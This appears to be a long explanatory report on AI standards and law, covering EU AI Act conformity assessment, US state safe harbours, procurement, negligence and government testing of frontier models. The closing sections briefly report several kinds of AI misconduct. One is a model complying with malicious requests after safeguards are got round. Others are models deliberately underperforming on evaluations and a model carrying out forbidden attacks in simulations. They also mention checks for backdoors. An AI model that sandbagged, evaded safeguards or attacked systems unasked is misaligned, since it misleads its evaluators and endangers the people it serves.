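JTC 21 is also working on datasets and bias, so fairness is spread over several documents. The provider of the CV tool would use one standard to identify discrimination as a risk, another to examine its training data and a third to measure errors. If these documents define terms differently, the provider could follow all of them and still not know whether the tool treats women fairly. A dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and identified the way the standards fit together as one of the main problems. They also criticised the drafts' structure, scope and level of technical detail.

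CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that a Commission decision in the Official Journal gave it legal effect on 14 October. The Commission had considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the same purpose but rejected it because its objectives and concept of risk differ from the Act's.

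EN 18286 covers only the provider's organisation, so companies still have no cited standard to rely on for the accuracy of a CV tool. The cybersecurity standard may be further along than some of the others, since a July draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), is on public sale. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but the standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites the final version.

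The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards requires that the text leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that its tests be reproducible and suitable for showing that a product meets the law. These requirements are hard to meet in a standard that, like the NIST framework, applies to every sector. The standards will probably give providers methods for choosing and justifying many of their limits, instead of specific numbers. Two CV tools could then follow the same standard and still differ considerably in how they treat women.

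Another item on the checklist is that requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of its maker. A quality-management standard can hardly meet this literally, because it is about how a company works.

### When a provider can assess its own system

The conformity assessment depends on the type of system. An outside assessor is called a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

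| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| CV screening, credit scoring and other uses in Annex III, apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition that picks people out of a crowd | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products under other EU laws, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws require, often a notified body |

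The CV tool's provider can assess its own compliance even if it follows no standard, and nobody outside the company has to repeat a test before the tool goes on sale. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 and uses the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

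Standards matter more for biometrics, because a provider can avoid an outside assessment only by following them. If the rules for biometric systems applied today, every provider would have to hire a notified body, because the standards on accuracy, robustness and the other technical requirements are still drafts.

The amended Act keeps the existing choice of assessment procedure for products under other EU laws. Some of those laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers may still do so when a product contains high-risk AI, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

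The triage assistant from the earlier examples falls under Annex III, which lists software for emergency triage, and would probably also be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Under the amendments, the company would follow the procedure for medical devices, so it could not approve its own product. The rules start on different dates for the two groups, and the amendments contain no rule for which date applies to a system in both, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one.

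If the CV tool passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. It keeps the declaration and documentation for ten years. The declaration is the provider's own statement, so the tool's CE mark is not an independent certificate.

### After the sale

The provider must follow a written monitoring plan to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs in use. The Commission was going to impose a single template for these plans, but under the amendments it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A voluntary template gives companies more freedom but may make their plans harder to compare.

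Employers must also assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using it. An employer that notices the tool rejecting nearly everyone over 50 must inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must normally report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning about them. Authorities can demand documents, test the tool and order the provider to correct or withdraw it.

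This supervision has to make up for the lack of an outside check before a system is sold. Its success will depend on whether the authorities have enough staff who can test AI systems. New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests this is a serious concern.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

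Some cases are clear. Correcting a spelling mistake on the CV tool's home screen is not a substantial modification. An employer that starts using the tool to decide whom to dismiss has changed the tool's purpose and becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

Other cases are harder. Suppose the tool uses a language model from an outside supplier, and the supplier replaces it with a newer version. The new model may be more accurate overall but rank people with foreign qualifications lower. The provider has to test the tool again to find out whether the change affects compliance. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the provider may not know that it needs to test again.

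Small changes can also add up. Suppose the gap between women and men is 1 percentage point at the original assessment, and the limit is 3. If each monthly update adds 0.3 points, no single update looks important, but after seven the gap is 3.1 points. The provider would notice this only if it compared each version with the original, instead of with the previous month's.

Planning helps because the provider can describe the monthly updates, set limits on their effects and test every version against those limits. But a vague plan such as "we will retrain the model to improve performance" could cover almost anything, so the plan should at least state what may change, which tests follow each change and which results would stop the update. Ferrario's retrained triage system raised a similar problem.

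Under a strict reading of "substantial modification", companies that need a notified body might have to pay for a new assessment after every major update. Some might postpone improvements, including those to safety, to avoid the expense. Under a lenient reading, people would rely on an assessment of a version that has since changed considerably. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and clear examples would help more than another general definition.

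### How missing standards delayed the law

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act took effect, and wanted them by 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one at the end of August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, under which small groups would finish the most delayed drafts and a standard that won enough votes at the public enquiry could skip the final vote.

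The high-risk rules for uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them until standards or other support was available, and to set a final date after which they would apply regardless. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates. They signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

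| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as CV screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union says it made the change mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. Legislators feared higher costs and different interpretations in different countries. Without standards, authorities in Spain could accept a CV tool that authorities in Poland reject under the same law.

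That argument is reasonable, but it is stronger for some systems than for others. Makers of biometric systems would have had to compete for a small number of notified bodies. The CV tool's provider assesses itself with or without standards, so it could have started complying in August 2026, though with less certainty about how the authorities would judge its work. Tools that rank job applicants are already in use, and applicants will now wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

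The new dates could also cause problems if the remaining standards are late again. When the Commission cited EN 18286, companies had less than 14 months, until December 2027, to read the standard, adapt their products and test them. The regulation requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time but does not provide for a further automatic delay.

A provider that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that signs its first customer for a CV tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the tool to hundreds more in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

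This rule makes sense for lifts, which a manufacturer may build to the same design for years. It suits software less well, because it rewards a company for rushing a product out before the deadline and then leaving its main faults unfixed, since a significant redesign would bring the product under the law. It also adds another vague threshold, as the Act uses "significant changes" in design for these older systems and "substantial modification" for those already assessed.

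### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers have had to supply documentation and respect copyright since August 2025, and those with the most capable models also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these obligations. Companies can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from industry, researchers and civil society. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

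The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, so signatories may rely on it to show that they comply, but it gives no presumption of conformity. If the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, believes that a signatory has broken the law, the signatory must answer with its own evidence. Its commitments under the code can still count in its favour when the Commission sets a fine. In the 2026 amendments, legislators cited the codes' "limited legal effect" as a reason to drop the Commission's power to approve them formally.

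The code's main advantage is speed. The experts finished it in about ten months, whereas JTC 21 had completed only one of its main standards more than three years after the Commission's first request. Being able to revise the document quickly is probably worth some loss of legal certainty, because models change every few months. A presumption of conformity based on testing methods from 2023 would still give companies good legal protection, even though those methods would no longer protect the public well.

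Both sets of rules apply when someone builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. The CV tool's provider needs a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and help the provider requires. The supplier's signature on the code of practice doesn't show whether the model ranks applicants fairly, so the provider has to test that itself.

Suppose instead that an employer skips the specialist tool and tells an ordinary chatbot to rank 500 CVs. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer then has to provide documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Developers therefore have a reason to put this restriction in their terms of use, which would leave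 a small employer with legal duties it can't realistically fulfil.

### Private bodies and fundamental rights

Standards for lifts and toys mostly concern engineering, but an AI standard may affect people's rights. Choosing equal error rates over equal precision in a standard on bias, for example, is a decision about fairness that legislators would normally make. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It said that it had asked CEN and CENELEC to involve experts on rights, and that more of them were taking part than is usual for product standards.

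Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see who the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and meeting minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September, questioned the Commission about how it monitored the standards, and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025).

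The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and pointed to the Commission's duty to monitor them closely. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of the law.

The Commission sent a detailed reply on 12 February 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover drafts and minutes. It added that publishing those documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission also said it did not hold a list of experts' employers. Under the committee's code of conduct,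 participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes.

The Commission's legal distinction may be correct, but it doesn't address much of the complaint. People can influence a standard only while it is a draft, and they gain the right to read it only after the important choices have been made. The commercial argument also applies much better to the text of a standard than to a list of employers, because the list is no substitute for the standard.

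The two sides disagree about who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 55% of JTC 21's members as representatives of companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be accurate, since the groups used different methods and an independent expert may also be a paid consultant. Publishing members' affiliations would help settle this.

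The Commission makes a better case on participation. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps to pay for this, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions, but the money has to cover standards of every kind. A large technology company can send several specialists to AI meetings for years more easily than these groups can.

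The Commission also points out that it reviews every standard, and that member states and the European Parliament can object after it cites one. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. These are real safeguards, but they work mainly as a veto. The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content, and it would struggle to reject a mediocre standard a few months before companies need it.

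Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed her case on the European Commission on 25 November without finding maladministration (Anjinho, 2026). But two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she called for more openness about how the standards bodies work. She cannot force the Commission to act, and her request came too late to affect EN 18286, though most of the other standards are still open to change.

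### Cost

A 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and others estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. Most of this cost does not depend on sales. If the CV tool's provider spends €200,000 and has 40 customers, that is €5,000 per customer, whereas a competitor with 4,000 customers would spend €50 per customer. The rules could therefore strengthen the large companies that critics already accuse of dominating the standards.

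Legislators have tried to reduce the burden on small firms. The amendments let them use a shorter form for technical documentation and, if they are not linked to other companies, follow parts of the quality-management rules in a simplified way. Standards should also save them money, because they can follow a published method instead of paying lawyers and engineers to interpret the Act. But they have to buy the standards first, and may need several for one product.

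The simplified rules can reduce only paperwork, because the level of protection that the Act requires stays the same. A small company's CV tool can unfairly reject as many people as a large company's, so its provider still has to test the tool properly.

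## How a voluntary framework gains legal weight in the United States

No federal law requires private developers to follow the AI RMF. The framework can still affect a company's legal position, because some state laws refer to it, government customers can write similar tasks into contracts, and courts can consider it when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. A few legislatures have created safe harbours, which protect a company from liability, or give it a defence, if it followed a named framework.

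### The Texas safe harbour

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits people from developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as encourage suicide or unlawfully discriminate by race, sex or age. The state attorney general enforces it, and individuals cannot sue under it. Penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, or up to $40,000 a day if a violation continues.

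Under section 552.105(e), a company "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through feedback, through testing such as red teaming, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review, unlike the other three methods, counts only if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework.

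Law firms describe this clause differently. Greenberg Traurig lists substantial compliance with the AI RMF as a separate protection. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition of protection for companies that discover a violation themselves. The wording supports the second reading, because it mentions the framework only in the part about internal reviews. A company that follows the AI RMF but first learns of its violation from the attorney general would have no defence under this clause, though it could still avoid a lawsuit by correcting the violation within 60 days.

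Suppose the provider of the CV-screening tool also sells it in Texas, and an internal review finds that an engineer deliberately lowered the scores of applicants over 50. The provider must then show substantial compliance. If the tool doesn't generate text, the generative AI profile is a poor fit, but the provider could point to the main AI RMF or to ISO/IEC 42001. The Act doesn't define substantial compliance, and the profile lists about 200 actions that NIST suggests but doesn't require. The provider would probably present its list of risks, its test results and the decisions that followed, and a judge would decide whether that was enough.

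The defence also has limited value because the Act prohibits so little. Under the Act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. A tool that accidentally rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones would therefore probably not violate the Act. It might violate federal employment law, but the Texas safe harbour gives no protection there.

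After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can ask a company for evidence about its AI system, including the system's known limitations, how it is monitored after release, and "any metrics" the company uses to evaluate it. A company that has worked through NIST's Measure function will have answers ready, but the Act does not require companies to have metrics.

### Colorado's repealed safe harbour

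Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.

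The law never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued in April to block the original law.

The signed text of the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not mention NIST and contains no framework defence. This contradicts Mills (2026), who reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that following the AI RMF can still be a defence. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the new act also omits the earlier law's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Compliance with the new act "is not a defense" to a claim under another law.

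Colorado now relies on disclosure. From 1 January 2027, an employer that uses the CV tool must notify applicants and explain a rejection within 30 days. Rejected applicants can correct false data and ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The tool's provider must tell the employer about its intended uses, training data and known limitations, and give instructions for monitoring it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), still a proposal in October, would also require the employer to disclose an applicant's score if it was a principal reason for the rejection.

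A provider that has followed the AI RMF should already have much of this information, but Colorado gives it no legal credit for using the framework. The change helps enforcement because an official can more easily check whether an explanation matches the software's records than whether a company complied with voluntary guidance.

It is unclear when enforcement will start. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the state must adopt the rules before 1 January 2027. Business groups complained about the tight timetable at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The legal news site LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement of both the new act and the old one. xAI has 28 days after the state finalises the rules to request a preliminary injunction, and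 the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court decides the request. If the state finalised the rules on 31 December, xAI could wait until 28 January to file.

### Duties to explain the use of standards

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, as Mills summarises it. The disclosure duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a document describing, among other things, how it approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

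SB 53 does not name the AI RMF, although the framework is an obvious candidate. A developer could explain that it uses only part of the AI RMF, or probably even that it considers the framework unsuitable for frontier models. But SB 53 requires the developer to comply with the document it publishes and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. If the developer promises to complete certain NIST tests before each release and then skips them, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

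A voluntary practice thus becomes binding once a developer publishes it, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and does little for a job applicant whom an AI system treats unfairly.

New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely. Under the New York act, the largest developers must also publish a safety framework, explain how they use recognised standards, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

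Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy after considering the latest version of the AI RMF or a similar standard. This is weaker than a duty to comply, because an operator can consider NIST's advice and reject it.

Companies outside these laws can also bind themselves unintentionally by claiming to follow the framework, because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive advertising. A small vendor that claims on its website to follow the AI RMF, but has never tested its product, takes a legal risk that a competitor making no such claim avoids.

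### Government contracts

When the US government buys AI, it can set conditions that it does not impose through regulation. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued one memorandum on agencies' use of AI (M-25-21) and another on their purchases of it (M-25-22).

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. M-25-22 directs agencies to write contracts that give them the information and access they need to comply.

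These practices overlap heavily with NIST's Map, Measure and Manage functions, though a vendor does not have to adopt the whole AI RMF. If a federal agency wanted the CV tool for its own recruitment, it would need evidence that the tool works for the jobs in question, and would probably ask the vendor for test results. If the contract promises those results and the vendor does not deliver them, the agency can seek a remedy under ordinary contract law without needing an AI statute.

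A third OMB memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, turns the White House's demand for neutral language models into contract terms. These terms cover two "unbiased AI principles": truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Procurement rules apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. They can also affect what other customers buy, because a vendor that has built a testing process for one large customer may find it cheaper to use the same process for everyone.

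### A framework as evidence of reasonable care

American courts can also use the AI RMF in negligence cases, even if no law mentions it. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Suppose the triage assistant ranks an 84-year-old as low priority and her condition worsens while she waits. Her lawyer might point out that NIST recommends testing under realistic conditions and that the company tested the assistant on hardly any patients her age. A company that had followed NIST's advice would present its records in its defence. The jury could give weight to either argument, but neither would decide the case by itself.

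The best-known American precedent is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have picked up. The owner argued that most other tugs had no such radio. The appeals court held the owner liable anyway, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a court could find a triage company negligent even if it and all its competitors had followed the AI RMF.

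In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a larger test on older patients would cost $50,000 and remove a 2% chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000, so the company should have run the test, whether or not a framework recommended it.

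Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the AI RMF makes them more likely to exist. The estimates that NIST asks for under Map 5 correspond to P and L. If a company recorded those estimates and then skipped a cheap test, its records would be some of the best evidence for the patient's lawyer. This helps the patient, but it may also lead some companies to record less.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will turn to AI frameworks "to demonstrate reasonable care", even though Colorado has dropped its formal defence. Other states have made such evidence more valuable by stopping companies from blaming their software, which leaves them to defend their own conduct. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the National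 Law Review. Mills reports that Connecticut made clear in October that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim.

### Whether safe harbours reward the right thing

Critics can fairly object that a safe harbour rewards the process rather than the result. If the CV tool's provider allowed a gap of up to 20 percentage points between women and men, a court could check whether the provider stayed within that limit, but nothing in the framework would show that the limit was far too lenient.

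The Texas defence is also more generous than Colorado's repealed one, which required a company to correct a violation as well as discover it. The Texas clause mentions only discovery, so under a literal reading a company could find a violation, leave it in place and escape a penalty. Judges may still decide that legislators expected a correction, since a separate section protects companies that fix a violation within 60 days of a notice. The European presumption of conformity is weaker, because authorities can rebut it.

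The best argument for a safe harbour is that it encourages companies to look for problems. Without protection, a provider that searches its own software for discrimination may create evidence for a lawsuit, while one that never looks creates none. This is a sound reason to protect companies that find and fix their faults, but a weaker reason to protect them for following a framework. Texas law doesn't require a company to follow a framework to qualify for protection if it discovers the violation through red teaming.

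Supporters can also point to cost and speed. The AI RMF is free, and a small company can use the same records for the Texas attorney general, a federal customer and a court in another state. In the two years Colorado spent passing, postponing and replacing a law it never enforced, NIST published its generative AI profile and began work on agents. But NIST can also be slow. It has not finished the revision the White House ordered more than sixteen months ago.

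Legislators could keep most of these benefits while protecting only companies that set their limits before testing and correct any violation they find. Alternatively, they could tie the defence to an independent outside assessment, which would give a court more to examine than a company's own files. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill in September 2026, and Senator McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary system of independent verification organisations.

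### What happens when NIST revises the framework

The Texas Act cites the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, so NIST can change the conditions of a state defence without a vote in Texas. If NIST removed advice on harmful bias from the profile, a company could stop following that advice and still comply. Revising only the main AI RMF, a separate document, would have less effect because the Act names the profile. Companies may also rely on another recognised framework, so a company that prefers the old approach could switch to ISO/IEC 42001.

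Timing is a bigger practical problem. Suppose a company follows the profile in March, NIST publishes a stricter one in April, and an internal review finds a violation in May. The Act has no transition period, so the company might lose its defence before it has time to adapt. Ohio avoided this in a 2018 law that protects companies with good cybersecurity programmes from some claims over data breaches. The law gives companies a year to adopt a new version of any framework it names.

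A legislature or agency can instead cite a fixed edition. The Colorado Department of Law's proposed rules for accessible websites, for example, adopt a web standard dated 12 December 2024 and exclude "any later amendments". Companies then know exactly what to follow, and the state keeps control of its own rules. But a fixed edition goes out of date. A law tied to NIST's 2024 profile would give companies little guidance on agents that can spend money or delete files.

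The federal change in terminology adds a smaller complication. Texas law quotes the profile's title, which begins with "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework", but NIST now writes "SI" in new documents. If NIST renamed the profile, a court would probably accept the renamed version as a successor or as another recognised framework, but a defendant might first have to argue for that reading.

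A revision matters less in the other settings. California and New York ask developers to explain their use of standards in general, so a developer would update its explanation. In a negligence case, the patient's lawyer could still quote the 2023 framework to show that the company should have known about unequal error rates, even if NIST had since deleted the passage.

### Attempts to override state laws

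On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. It also called for a bill to override conflicting state laws, except on subjects such as child safety and states' own use of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Texas, California and New York laws remain valid unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

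The order criticised Colorado's original ban on algorithmic discrimination, saying it might cause false outputs. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July named the same law, which Colorado had already repealed.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. It would suspend state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The suspension would cover state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan did too little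 about the dangers of advanced AI.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be most at risk from this draft, because they regulate companies that develop models. Colorado's rules for employers might survive because they concern the use of AI, but its documentation duties for developers would be in doubt. The Texas Act covers both development and use, so courts might have to separate the two. If Congress removed a Texas prohibition, companies would no longer need the safe harbour from it. Federal procurement rules would not change. The effect on negligence claims would depend on whether the final text also covered law made by courts.

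Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A federal duty of care could give the AI RMF more legal weight even as state safe harbours disappeared, because companies across the country would need evidence that they had been careful.

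Texas might stop enforcing its law before a court orders it to. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June 2025, he wrote that if federal law prohibited state enforcement, he would instruct agencies to make sure Texas did not lose federal funding.

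## How governments test the most capable models

Governments also test AI models themselves, mainly the most capable ones and often before release. Officials want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon. They are less interested in whether it suits a particular hospital or employer. Submitting models for testing is officially voluntary for American developers. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and critics now argue that, in practice, developers of such models need official permission to release them.

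### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests commercial models for the US government. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but nearly all its work has so far appeared under the older name.

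CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, which continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

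Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a model completes 3 of 50 hacking tasks with its safeguards and 35 without them. The first figure measures what an ordinary user can get from the product, and the second measures what someone could do after stealing a copy or finding a way around the safeguards.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Its other tasks include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. A foreign buyer might therefore want to see the centre's methods before accepting its assessment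 of a Chinese model that competes with an American one.

Few people see the results for American models. Developers can use them to improve their products, and experts from other agencies take part in the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some tests take place in classified settings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal article saying that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI.

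The public has learned more about Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the models. It has also assessed GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released in June 2026.

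### How evaluators test for a dangerous ability

Most benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a research institute in Washington, recommends that tests for dangerous abilities instead measure what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. To assess the threat to a town's water supply, for example, evaluators could proceed as follows:

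1. They define the harm and a threshold, such as taking over the computers that control the pumps.
2. They describe the attacker, perhaps a small criminal group that can buy ordinary malware but has no expert on pump controls.
3. They identify the obstacle that stops this group at present, such as finding an unknown flaw in the control software.
4. They measure how far the model changes the speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or expertise of the attack.

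The result is a measure of uplift, the subject of the draft guidance on which NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

Tests give stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time, or that it deliberately underperformed. Criminals can also repeat failed attacks and keep looking for better methods for years after the evaluators finish.

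Comparing a new model with older ones can show that it is more skilled, but does not measure uplift, which is how much it would help a real attacker. In December 2024 the American centre and its British counterpart published the results of tests they ran on OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The American centre gave o1 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model the centre tested.

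### The British institute

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body the UK government founded in 2023. Like CAISI, it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation for early access to models. It publishes more than CAISI does about named American models, and it gives away Inspect, the testing software it developed, so that outsiders can run similar tests.

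AISI also studies how models behave when they have a choice. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulations more often than older OpenAI models did, a result that concerns the model's inclination as well as its ability. Inclination matters because better safeguards against malicious users would not stop a model that attacks other computers without being asked.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

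NIST has a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), for testing models on data their developers have never seen. It launched in July, and NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral service. A data provider gives NIST a meaningful task and a dataset that nobody else can access. A model provider submits a model, which NIST runs on the data in an isolated environment. NIST then publishes the model's name, the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty.

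Data providers see how leading models perform on their own problem without building a test themselves. Keeping the data private helps prevent contamination but, as with Gray Swan's tests, makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

The programme is still small, having started with three tests and results from one model. The tests concern image analysis, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists their subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests in four phases but gives no dates for the later phases.

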